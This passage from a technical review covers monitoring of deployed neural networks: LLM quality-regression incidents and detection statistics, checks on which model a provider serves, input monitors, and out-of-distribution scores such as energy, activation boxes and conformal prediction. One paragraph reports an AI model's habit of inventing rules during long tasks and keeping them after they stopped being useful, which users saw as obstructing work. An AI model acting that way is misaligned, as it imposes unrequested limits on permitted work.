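| 16% | 73.6% | about 610 |
| 100% | 40% | about 16 |

The formula assumes that answers vary equally in both sets. Allowing for the greater variation at lower accuracy raises the three results to about 247,000, 680 and 20.

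If engineers test each group of servers separately, the last row applies to the faulty group, and they can detect with a few dozen questions a fault that would barely show in the average over a quarter of a million. But they have to know which groups to compare, and with many groups they need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

Giving both versions the same questions also helps, because it removes variation caused by differences in question difficulty. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that this reduced the required sample by a median factor of 2.15. The gain can be far larger when the two versions are the same model and always choose the most likely token. In the ideal case, only the fault changes answers, and it only turns right answers into wrong ones. With 2,500 questions, about eight answers would then get worse and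 none would improve. Six such changes are enough for a statistically significant result in a test of whether more answers got worse than better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a test of this kind.

Public monitoring is rarely that sensitive. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one independent tracker gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. A single day's result is statistically significant only if accuracy changes by at least 13.8 percentage points. Combining the results of 1,400 tasks lowers that threshold to 2.3 points.

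### Later incidents

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes and no single large one. The clearest was a bug in *constrained sampling*, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug made some answers switch language mid-sentence and affected under 0.25% of sessions. The team also tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and took those machines out of service.

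Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in the product around the model. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. Second, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, an instruction that wider tests later linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation. The third change was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared earlier reasoning on every later turn, making the model forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

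*Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes garbled text, repetition and rare characters that the Chinese company's GLM-5 models produced under heavy load. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, in May 2026 OpenAI fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5 in Codex, but did not say what the issues were.

Faults that produce error messages are much easier to handle. On July 25, 2026, a faulty configuration update disrupted OpenAI's login system and other services. OpenAI (2026) reports that everything was working again within about three hours.

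Users can also mistake a deliberate restriction for a fault, because a bug, a company policy and a learned habit could all look from outside like a model obstructing the work. *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic secretly limited some answers about language-model research when it launched Claude Fable 5, to stop people from using it to build other AI models. The company withdrew the limits after two days and admitted that it should have told users about them. It attributed other complaints to the model's habit of inventing rules during long tasks and keeping them after they stopped being useful.

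### Comparison with a trusted implementation

Engineers can look for software faults by running the same weights and prompt through a second program that they trust, usually a slower and simpler one. An exact comparison will raise false alarms, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations, and an inference engine may change that order whenever it changes the batch size. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258.

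The same rounding can also cause a real fault. *Ekka* lists a vLLM bug in which a running total in bfloat16 accumulated errors. A bfloat16 total that counts up in ones stops at 256.

When generated text is compared token by token, differences after the first one mean little, because the two programs are then continuing from different texts. A better method gives both programs the same text and compares their scores for each next token. If the reference program gives two tokens almost equal scores, a switch between them is probably harmless. There is probably a bug if the tested program ranks first a token that the reference scores very low, or if it ranks another token above one that the reference scores far higher than the rest.

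*Ekka* makes the same kind of comparison inside the network. One of its examples is Gemma 3, an open Google model. In most of the model's layers, each token can attend only to nearby tokens, but every sixth layer has no such limit. A configuration error in vLLM applied the limit to every layer. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and in a simple word problem the model calculated a bill of $100 instead of $29. The developers took three months to find the cause.

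The tool records the activations of both programs and matches their components, which can be difficult because a fast engine may merge three operations into one. It then calculates an error ratio for each component. Let $X_T$ be the output of the tested program, $X_R$ the output of the reference at the same low precision, and $Y_R$ the reference's output in float32. The ratio is in essence

$$\frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert},$$

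where the bars measure the size of a difference. Suppose low precision moves the reference's output by 0.004. A tested output that is 0.005 away from $Y_R$ has a ratio of 1.25, which rounding can explain. One that is 0.1 away has a ratio of 25.

Errors carry over into later components, so *Ekka* looks for the first component from which the ratio stays high. In its tests on 17 real bugs, ratios were well below 1.5 for healthy components and from 3.1 to 1,093 for faulty ones. With up to three suspects per attempt, it found the faulty component about 80% of the time, and it later found four new bugs that developers confirmed. The wide gap in ratios is encouraging, but most of the 17 bugs were serious enough that somebody had reported them. The method also needs a correct reference and cannot find a mistake that both programs share.

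### Checking which model a provider runs

Customers who use a model over the internet cannot inspect its weights or activations. The provider may have replaced the advertised model with a smaller or *quantized* one, which stores its weights with fewer bits. If the advertised model has public weights, customers can run a copy and compare its answers with the provider's.

*Model equality testing*, a method from 2024, collects many answers from a service and from the model's reference weights, then measures the distance between the two sets. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times, measuring the distance after each shuffle. If the original distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service and the reference weights probably differ. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit that used this method and found that a third of the tested services for Meta's Llama models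 deviated from the reference weights.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that different inference software can produce a large distance even with the same model, so the previous result does not show that a third of the services were cheating or faulty. The test can also miss real substitutions. For smaller models, it detected quantized versions less than 20% of the time. When a provider secretly sent only 20% of requests to a different model, the test did no better than chance.

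Some tests need fewer queries. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) collects one answer from the provider to each ordinary prompt and generates many answers to the same prompt with the public model. It scores all the answers and records the rank of the provider's answer. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely over many prompts, whereas a different model will tend to produce too many high or low ranks. Using ordinary prompts also makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize the audit and send only the audit's requests to the right model. *API-TAIL* (2026) does not generate comparison answers for each prompt. It calculates how likely the provider's answers are under the claimed model and counts the very unlikely ones, after adjusting for the temperature.

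*One Token Is Enough* relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, each model gives some numbers more often than others. These numbers differ between models, so the pattern over many one-token answers can identify the model.

### Checks during operation

A test on a separate machine would have missed Anthropic's routing error, because the software on each server was working as configured. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Such tests have to send questions along the same path as users' requests and record which server, chip and software version handled each one. OpenAI's Codex team began linking users' complaints to the hardware that had produced the answer, and moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as outside users.

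Specific symptoms can be much easier to detect than a fall in average accuracy. Unexpected characters or languages appeared in the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu, and Anthropic now tests for such characters before it deploys new software. If one answer in 100,000 normally contains characters from an unexpected script, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000, an operator who checks 5,000 answers would expect to find about five instead of almost none. This check cannot detect fluent mistakes, but it requires few resources and no correct answers for comparison.

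Software can also check its own records while it runs. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a safeguard for the key-value cache, which hundreds of requests may share on one GPU. The server divides the cache into pages and gives each page a tag that changes whenever the page passes to another request. Before certain operations read from the cache, the server checks that the pages and tags match those it recorded for the request, and aborts the request if they don't. In Cloudflare's measurements, this reduced throughput by less than 1%. The check can stop a request from using another user's data, but it cannot detect errors in the values stored on that request's own pages.

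## Checking inputs before the network uses them

A network whose weights, chips and software are all sound can still fail on an input that its training did not prepare it for. An *input monitor* is designed to catch such inputs before the network processes them. It examines the input and the conditions in which a sensor recorded it, but never the network's activations or outputs.

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several ways in which an image can depart from the training data:

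- *Sensor defects*, such as noise from a damaged camera.
- *Changed conditions*, such as fog or darkness.
- *New kinds of object*, such as a dog on the road when the network has no label for dogs.
- *Familiar objects in an unfamiliar form*, such as an overturned truck.

Sensor defects and changed conditions alter how a scene looks, a change researchers call *covariate shift*. New objects and unfamiliar forms alter what the scene contains. Dario and colleagues call both *semantic shift*, while Ferreira and colleagues use the term only for unfamiliar forms.

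### Rules for the operating conditions

The simplest input monitor checks a measured value against each condition of the operational design domain. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for a drone that looks for people on a landing site, as an air taxi might. The monitor accepts an image only if the drone is 20 to 50 metres above the ground, flies no faster than 10 metres per second, tilts its camera by at most 10 degrees and stays inside a permitted area. These limits are set because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the image, tilt changes a person's outline, and the background beyond the airfield contains trees, cars and houses.

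The monitor has to calculate the drone's height above the ground, because satellite positioning gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. It looks up the ground's elevation in a stored map and subtracts it from the satellite height. If the satellite height is 135 metres and the ground elevation is 95, the drone is 40 metres above the ground and the image passes.

Rules like these are single comparisons, so engineers can verify them by testing values just inside and just outside each limit. They can also prove that the program rejects every measurement out of range. This proof doesn't show that the limits are well chosen. Torens and colleagues based theirs on their training data and engineering judgment.

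The team flew twelve test flights, all but the first over mannequins, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Over all flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the limits, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. The gain is large partly because the team deliberately broke the limits on six of the flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

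### Conditions that are hard to specify or measure

The United Nations adopted rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the geography, roads, weather, lighting and other road users for which they designed a system, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so no such description can be complete.

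Combinations of conditions are a particular problem. A safe landing speed depends on the weather and visibility, so a speed and a visibility that are each acceptable may be dangerous together. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider many of these links almost impossible to define in advance, and derive the domain from recorded operating conditions instead. Each recorded condition i gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into

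$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

If a new condition scores 0.5 against one recorded condition, 0.4 against another and almost 0 against the rest, its combined score is about 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The monitor accepts the condition if this score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejects no more than a chosen share of normal conditions. The method can learn that high speed and poor visibility never occurred together only if the data include both speed and visibility.

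Other conditions are easy to state but hard to measure. The runway system that Dario and colleagues tested was meant for clear daylight without fog, but their images had no weather data. Their monitor therefore checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, for example whether the aircraft was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone, includes a check that should detect poor visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the condition or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected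 three of the nine. These cases came to light because of crashes, so they don't show how often the check works.

A text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, accepts that driver assistance systems may fail to recognize certain environmental conditions, since the driver is supposed to stay in control. The driver is a weak safeguard, however, if they don't know that the system has stopped detecting its surroundings properly. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), this may have been the case in the nine crashes. In the letter, sent in July during the investigation, NHTSA asks Tesla which conditions its system cannot recognize and how much time passes between when an obstruction first appears, when the system recognizes it and when it warns the driver.

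One design principle in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) is that a monitor should not fail for the same reason as the function it monitors. A visibility check that uses the same cameras as the driving system is hard to reconcile with this principle.

### Image statistics

A monitor can also measure properties of the image itself. Torens and colleagues chose four after interviewing experts, and scaled each to lie between 0 and 1:

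- *Brightness* is the average grey level.
- *Saturation* is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
- *Entropy* measures how varied the grey levels are and serves as a substitute for contrast.
- *Edge content* is the share of pixels where a filter finds a sharp change in grey level.

With 256 grey levels, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at level i. An image with a single grey level has an entropy of 0. One that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all levels equally has the maximum of 8. Dividing by 8 gives the scaled value.

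In a *quantile test*, engineers calculate a property such as brightness for every training image, fit a curve to the results and mark off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. If 99% of the training images have a brightness between 0.25 and 0.70, the monitor rejects an image with a brightness of 0.80. If the monitor checks several properties, it rejects an image when any one is out of range.

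Each additional property gives a normal image another chance to fail. If k properties are independent and each test rejects 1% of normal images, the monitor rejects a share of 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

| Properties tested | Normal images rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

With four properties, a camera that delivers 30 images a second would cause about 4,250 false rejections an hour, assuming the network could handle the rejected images. Reducing the rate for each property to 0.25% would bring the total back to about 1%, but the wider ranges would let more bad images through. Properties are rarely independent. For example, a dark image often has few edges too. At 1% per property, the total can therefore be anywhere between 1%, if the same images fail every test, and 4%, if no image fails more than one.

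Testing properties separately also misses unusual combinations. Suppose brightness and saturation normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both is unremarkable, but one 1.5 above in brightness and 1.5 below in saturation is very unusual, even though it passes both tests. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for correlations. It is about 1.5 for the first image and 6.7 for the second.

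The ranges are reliable only if the sample used to set them is representative. Dario and colleagues trained on 6,410 images, but these showed only 22 runways, and images of the same runway are very similar. Images of another ordinary runway could fall outside the ranges.

A monitored property must also change when the defect occurs. For one flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but edge content never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 in the other images. A monitor without the edge test would probably have missed the blur.

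### Reconstructing the input

An *autoencoder* is a second network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Engineers train it on normal images only, so it should rebuild these well and unfamiliar ones badly. The residual is the *reconstruction error*, usually the average squared difference between the n original pixels xⱼ and the rebuilt pixels x̂ⱼ:

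$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2.$$

The monitor rejects an image if its reconstruction error e exceeds nearly all the values measured on normal images held out from the autoencoder's training. This requires no list of properties and no examples of bad images. However, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn that such methods need clean training data. If some of the "normal" training images were taken through a dirty lens, the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct the dirt as well.

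A new kind of object can still have a low reconstruction error, because an autoencoder learns to rebuild edges, surfaces and textures rather than whole objects, and a new object may consist of the same elements. A plain grey crate on a grey road is easy to rebuild even if no crate appeared in training, whereas a familiar hedge with thousands of leaves is difficult. Averaging the error over the whole image also hides small objects. If an object covers 1% of the image and its pixels have ten times the usual error, the average rises by only 9%, which may be less than the normal difference between a simple scene and a cluttered one.

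Engineers can compress the image more, but then the autoencoder also rebuilds normal images less accurately. They can also test each part of the image separately, but this causes more false alarms, as adding properties does. A blurred image may have an unusually low reconstruction error because it contains little fine detail to rebuild, so the monitor should check for errors that are too low as well as too high.

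Christensen and colleagues leave neural detectors out of their method because a learned monitor needs its own training and safety argument, and arguably its own operational design domain.

### Slow changes in the stream

Some changes are too small to show in any single image. Suppose brightness normally averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a film of dirt gradually lowers the average to 0.45. A test that rejects 1% of clean images will now reject about 2%, which is easy to overlook. The average over a window of 100 independent images has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A test on this average, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would detect the dirt in about 99% of windows.

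Averaging over a window delays detection. If the dirt appeared all at once, a sliding window would at first contain mostly clean images, and its average would typically cross the threshold after about 52 new images. The images in the window also have to be independent. Thirty frames of the same tunnel wall contain little more information than one, and a window full of them could cause a false alarm. If the system samples an image every ten seconds to avoid this, detection takes about nine minutes. Detecting a change half as large with the same reliability requires a window of 400 images.

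Kaakai and Raffi argue that a single wrong answer rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, while persistent errors make a dangerous combination of failures more likely. If so, some delay in detecting errors is tolerable. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor that gains time by learning to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its domain.

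Results from several inputs or windows can also together justify an alarm when no single result would. Hodge and colleagues mention a time-series detector that uses *Fisher's method* to combine them. If five independent tests each give a result that has a 10% chance of occurring in normal operation, the combined probability is about 1.1%.

Windows can also reveal a change in the mix of inputs, such as a rise in the share of night images from 10% to 60%, even though each image may still be familiar. They can reveal a frozen camera, which can deliver the same normal image indefinitely. But a window is of little use for detecting an overturned truck that is in view for three seconds.

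In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that operators use input drift as a stand-in for accuracy because the correct answers are often unavailable. This stand-in can miss errors. Let x be an input and y the correct answer. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x), the probability of each answer for a given input, stays the same. In *concept drift*, p(y|x) changes. If a city gives an existing road marking a new meaning, for example, the network's answers become wrong, but no test on the inputs alone can detect this because the images look the same as before.

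### What each method can detect

The table is a rough guide, since the results depend on the properties measured and the size of the change.

| Change | Rules | Image statistics | Reconstruction | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor defect | Only with a separate sensor check | Often, if a property responds to the defect | Often for noise, less reliably for blur | Gradual defects and frozen images |
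| Changed conditions | If the system can measure them | Often | Often | Yes, after a delay |
| New kind of object | No | Rarely | Sometimes, especially if it is large and has unusual texture | Only if it appears often |
| Familiar object in an unfamiliar form | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Only if it becomes common, such as winter clothes |

Rules and simple statistics work best for detecting changes that affect the whole image or situation. They are weakest at checking the content of a scene, which often matters most for pedestrian detection.

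### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The weakness of all these methods is that they measure how unusual an input is rather than whether the network can handle it. In moderate fog, Dario and colleagues' runway network went wrong on 26% of images, compared with 20% without added fog, but the image-statistics monitor rejected 79%, and most of those rejections were false alarms. Dario and colleagues consider such caution acceptable if the conditions are rare, but it would make the system almost useless at a foggy airport.

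Accepting an input that the network gets wrong is more dangerous than rejecting one it would handle correctly. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign detector that fails to learn a particular sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. The sign is in the training data, so an input monitor has no basis for rejecting it. Nor does it have a basis for rejecting an ordinary image when the fault is a flipped bit in one of the network's weights. An adversarial image may also pass, since the attacker's tiny changes barely affect brightness or edge content.

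One partial remedy is to set the limits by testing the network. Kaakai and Raffi did this for a Renault system that classifies photographs of welds. They altered the brightness and blur of test images and set the limits where the classifier's score dropped sharply. The monitor still checks only the image during operation, but its limits are now based on how much brightness and blur can change before the classifier's performance suffers.

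In an independent test on 11,000 images, the monitor flagged 90% to 100% of those with medium or strong disturbances, depending on the type of disturbance. Between a fifth and a third of its alarms were for images with slight disturbances or none. That share would be higher on a production line where few images are degraded. The test also counted an alarm as correct if the image was badly disturbed, whether or not the classifier misclassified the weld, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the monitor would prevent.

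Limits of this kind apply to only one version of a network. A retrained classifier may tolerate more or less blur than the old one, so engineers have to repeat the tests.

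## Checking a network's internal signals and answers

An input monitor examines only the image, while other monitors read the network's activations, the scores in its last layer or its final answer. These signals depend on the weights as well as the input, so they can also reflect a gap in the training data or a corrupted weight. However, Dario and colleagues point out that an alarm doesn't show whether the input was strange or the network misread an ordinary one.

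Most of these monitors calculate a score and reject the input or answer if the score is too high. Researchers compare them by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. In many experiments a "bad case" is an unfamiliar image rather than a wrong answer, so the results are less informative about safety.

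### Scores in the last layer

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a number zₖ, called a *logit*. Softmax converts the logits into shares:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest monitor rejects an answer if the largest share is below a threshold. An alternative is the *energy score*, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement:

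$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Large logits give a low energy, so the monitor rejects inputs whose energy is too high. Two invented images show the difference:

| Image | Logit for "pedestrian" | Logit for "cyclist" | Logit for "clear road" | Largest softmax share | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 6 | 93.6% | −10.07 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 93.6% | −4.07 |

Each logit of image A is 6 higher than the corresponding logit of image B. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so its outputs are the same for both images. The energy also reflects the overall level of the logits. If the network normally produces logits around 10 for pedestrians, image B has activated it unusually weakly, which is visible in the energy but not in the softmax outputs.

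Liu and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, gave a softmax share of 1.0 to a normal CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

They then tested the network on six collections of unfamiliar images, with each monitor's threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. The softmax monitor accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy monitor 33%. The energy monitor's average AUROC was only one percentage point higher, at 91.9% compared with 90.9%, and on photographs of textures it was lower, at 85.2% compared with 88.5%. Much of the energy monitor's advantage therefore depends on where engineers set the threshold.

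Ordinary training also doesn't guarantee that familiar images will have a low energy. The training loss depends only on the softmax shares, so adding 6 to every logit of an image changes the energy but not the loss. Liu and colleagues addressed this by training the network further on a large set of unrelated images, with a penalty when the energy of those images was too low. The share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepted fell to 3.3%. But the unfamiliar inputs that the network receives in operation may not resemble the ones used in training.

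The best score also varies between networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared three scores and found that softmax worked best for one version of ResNet-50, energy for the smaller MobileNetV3, and the largest logit alone for Swin Transformer.

### Boxes around normal activations

A *box monitor* records which activations are normal for each class. *Outside the Box* (2019) introduced the method, which uses only training images that the network classified correctly. Suppose engineers watch two neurons in a late layer, and six correctly classified pedestrians produce these pairs of activations:

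(1, 4), (2, 4), (2, 5), (6, 1), (6, 2), (7, 2)

The smallest and largest values of each neuron define a box. The first neuron ranges from 1 to 7 and the second from 1 to 5. When the network classifies a new image during operation, the monitor looks up the box for the predicted class. If the network predicts "pedestrian" and the activations are (4, 3), the monitor accepts the prediction because both values are in range.

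However, no training image came close to (4, 3). The six points form two groups, perhaps people seen from the front and from the side, and the box includes the empty space between them. Engineers can instead group similar points and draw a box around each group:

| Boxes for "pedestrian" | First neuron | Second neuron | Total area | Result for (4, 3) | Result for (2.1, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
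| One | 1 to 7 | 1 to 5 | 24 | accept | accept |
| Two | 1 to 2, or 6 to 7 | 4 to 5, or 1 to 2 | 2 | reject | reject |

With the two smaller boxes, the monitor rejects the suspicious point, but it also rejects (2.1, 4.5), which is just outside them and probably harmless. With six boxes, each would contain a single point, and the monitor would reject almost every new image. Using more boxes therefore catches more unusual activations but requires more training images to avoid false alarms.

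Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, reduce this problem by measuring how far a point lies outside the boxes. One of their scores counts the out-of-range neurons, and another adds up the distances. For (4, 3), both neurons are out of range whichever small box the monitor uses, and the distances add up to 3. For (2.1, 4.5), only one neuron is out of range, by 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 on the total distance would reject the first point and accept the second.

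The predicted class may be uncertain, so the team also weights each class's score by its softmax share. If the network gives "pedestrian" 60% and "cyclist" 40%, and the distances to their nearest boxes are 3 and 8, the combined score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.

A convolutional layer calculates each feature at every position in the image. If each position had its own limits, a pedestrian standing further to the left would trigger false alarms. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore record only each feature's minimum, its maximum and the share of positions where it is active. The number of boxes for each class is the square root of its number of training images, so a class with 5,000 images gets 70 boxes.

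#### The choice of layer

Early layers respond to edges and colours, while late layers respond more to the content that determines the answer. Yahiaoui and colleagues first monitored only the layer just before the logits, then added earlier convolutional layers. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, adding three layers per block raised the AUROC for very different images, such as handwritten digits, from 83.5% to 90.0%. The AUROC for unfamiliar objects in otherwise similar photographs fell from 79.6% to 77.1%. Those photographs have ordinary edges and colours, so the early layers mostly add noise.

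Using more boxes improved detection on CIFAR-10 but slightly reduced it for similar photographs on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images for setting the limits.

The best layer to monitor may differ between tasks. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a monitor for objects that a network misses in laser scans, which worked better with earlier layers than with the last one. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed rule for choosing a layer, so engineers have to compare several on their own network.

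### Stored patterns and distances

A simpler monitor records only which neurons are on. After ReLU, a neuron is either at zero or above it, so four neurons might give the pattern 1011. The monitor stores the patterns from training and rejects an image whose pattern is too different from all of those stored for its class. It has to allow some difference because 40 neurons have about a trillion possible patterns, and most normal images won't match a stored one exactly. The patterns take up little memory, but they don't show how large each activation is. If a flipped bit raises an activation from 2 to 2 million, the neuron still counts as "on", although the range limits used against hardware errors would catch the change.

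Another approach measures the distance to the centre of each class. Let h be the list of activations, μₖ the average list for class k, and Σ a matrix that describes how the activations vary together within a class. The score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any centre:

$$d(h) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)}.$$

This works well if each class forms one compact cloud, but the six pedestrians don't form one. Their average is exactly (4, 3), so the point that resembles none of them has a distance of zero and looks normal. A *nearest-neighbour* monitor avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest training images, but it has to store the training images' activations and search through them.

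Yahiaoui and colleagues compared these methods on standard test collections. Their results are AUROCs in per cent, with the box scores weighted by class probability:

| Method | CIFAR-10, very different images | CIFAR-10, similar images | ImageNet, very different images | ImageNet, similar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 90.7 | 88.0 | 85.2 | 76.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.7 | 84.2 | 74.3 | 55.4 |
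| Nearest neighbours | 93.0 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 71.1 |
| Boxes, counting neurons out of range | 94.5 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 78.6 |
| SCALE, which rescales activations before scoring | 86.4 | 84.8 | 96.5 | 81.4 |

Boxes did best on CIFAR-10 and SCALE on ImageNet. All the methods did worse on similar images, and on ImageNet the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing.

#### Two tests on wrong answers

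Dario and colleagues tested a box monitor on their runway detector, using 2,212 undamaged test images. The monitor caught a fifth of the detector's errors and raised false alarms on 6.6% of all images. A monitor based on brightness and other image statistics caught about as many errors but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

The box monitor did much worse on damaged images. With the strongest added noise, the detector failed on 82% of images, and the box monitor caught only 6% of those failures. One likely reason is that it checks the activations behind each detected runway, so it may have nothing to check when noise makes the detector miss the runway. The image-statistics monitor rejected every image at this noise level, including those the detector got right.

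In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained a small network to predict a ResNet-50's mistakes from its activations at five points. The idea is that activations change more abruptly from layer to layer when the network is about to make a mistake. Over three training runs on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one of the three detectors was no better than guessing.

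The evidence for the idea itself is weak. The measured change between layers was only 1.9% larger for wrong answers, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, that difference alone would give an AUROC of about 55%. Removing the frequency analysis raised the detector's score from 90.9% to 95.8%, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. The comparison with older methods is also doubtful. The Mahalanobis distance scored 32.7%, so reversing its output would have given 67.3%, far better than any of the other older methods, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

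### Repeated runs and ensembles

Another sign of trouble is an answer that changes when the network changes slightly. *Dropout* is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen activations. A monitor can leave it on during operation, run the network on the same image several times and measure how much the answers vary. An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained networks, and a monitor can measure how much their answers differ.

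Averaging the outputs of several networks discards information about how much they disagree. Suppose four networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02. The average is 0.5, the same as if all four had given 0.5. Four outputs of 0.5 would indicate that the image is ambiguous, perhaps because a figure is half hidden. When the networks are confident but contradict one another, as here, it suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image.

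These methods require a lot of computation. According to Arunan J, dropout monitoring usually takes 10 to 50 runs per image, and an ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the available approximations are either too slow for real-time systems or too unreliable for safety-critical ones. Agreement between networks is also weak evidence that their answer is correct if they share a fault. For example, five networks trained on the same summer photographs may all miss the same person in a winter coat.

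### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. Engineers first collect n labelled images that the network did not train on. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the softmax share of the correct label, so a high number means the network gave the right answer little weight. They then choose a tolerable miss rate α, sort the numbers from smallest to largest, and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new image x, the set C(x) contains every label with a softmax share of at least 1 − q.

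For example, with 99 images and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest number. If q is 0.85, the set contains every label with a share of at least 15%. An image with 60% for "pedestrian", 30% for "cyclist" and 10% for "clear road" gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the set contains more than one label, or a vehicle could slow down for both.

The guarantee for the correct answer y is

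$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This argument requires the new image to be *exchangeable* with the 99 others, which means that all orders of the 100 images are equally likely. The new image's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however good or bad the network is, although a poor network produces larger sets.

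The assumption fails when the environment changes. If engineers collect the 99 images in clear weather and the vehicle then drives into fog, the correct labels will tend to get smaller shares, and the sets may miss them much more than 10% of the time. The monitor can't measure how often this happens without the correct labels. Consecutive video frames are also a problem, because they resemble each other far more than they resemble the 99 images.

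Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average. If five-sixths of the driving is by day, coverage of 99% by day and 45% by night gives 90% overall. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with a single label, which a vehicle is most likely to act on. In principle, all of the permitted misses could be confident wrong answers.

### Rules that answers should obey

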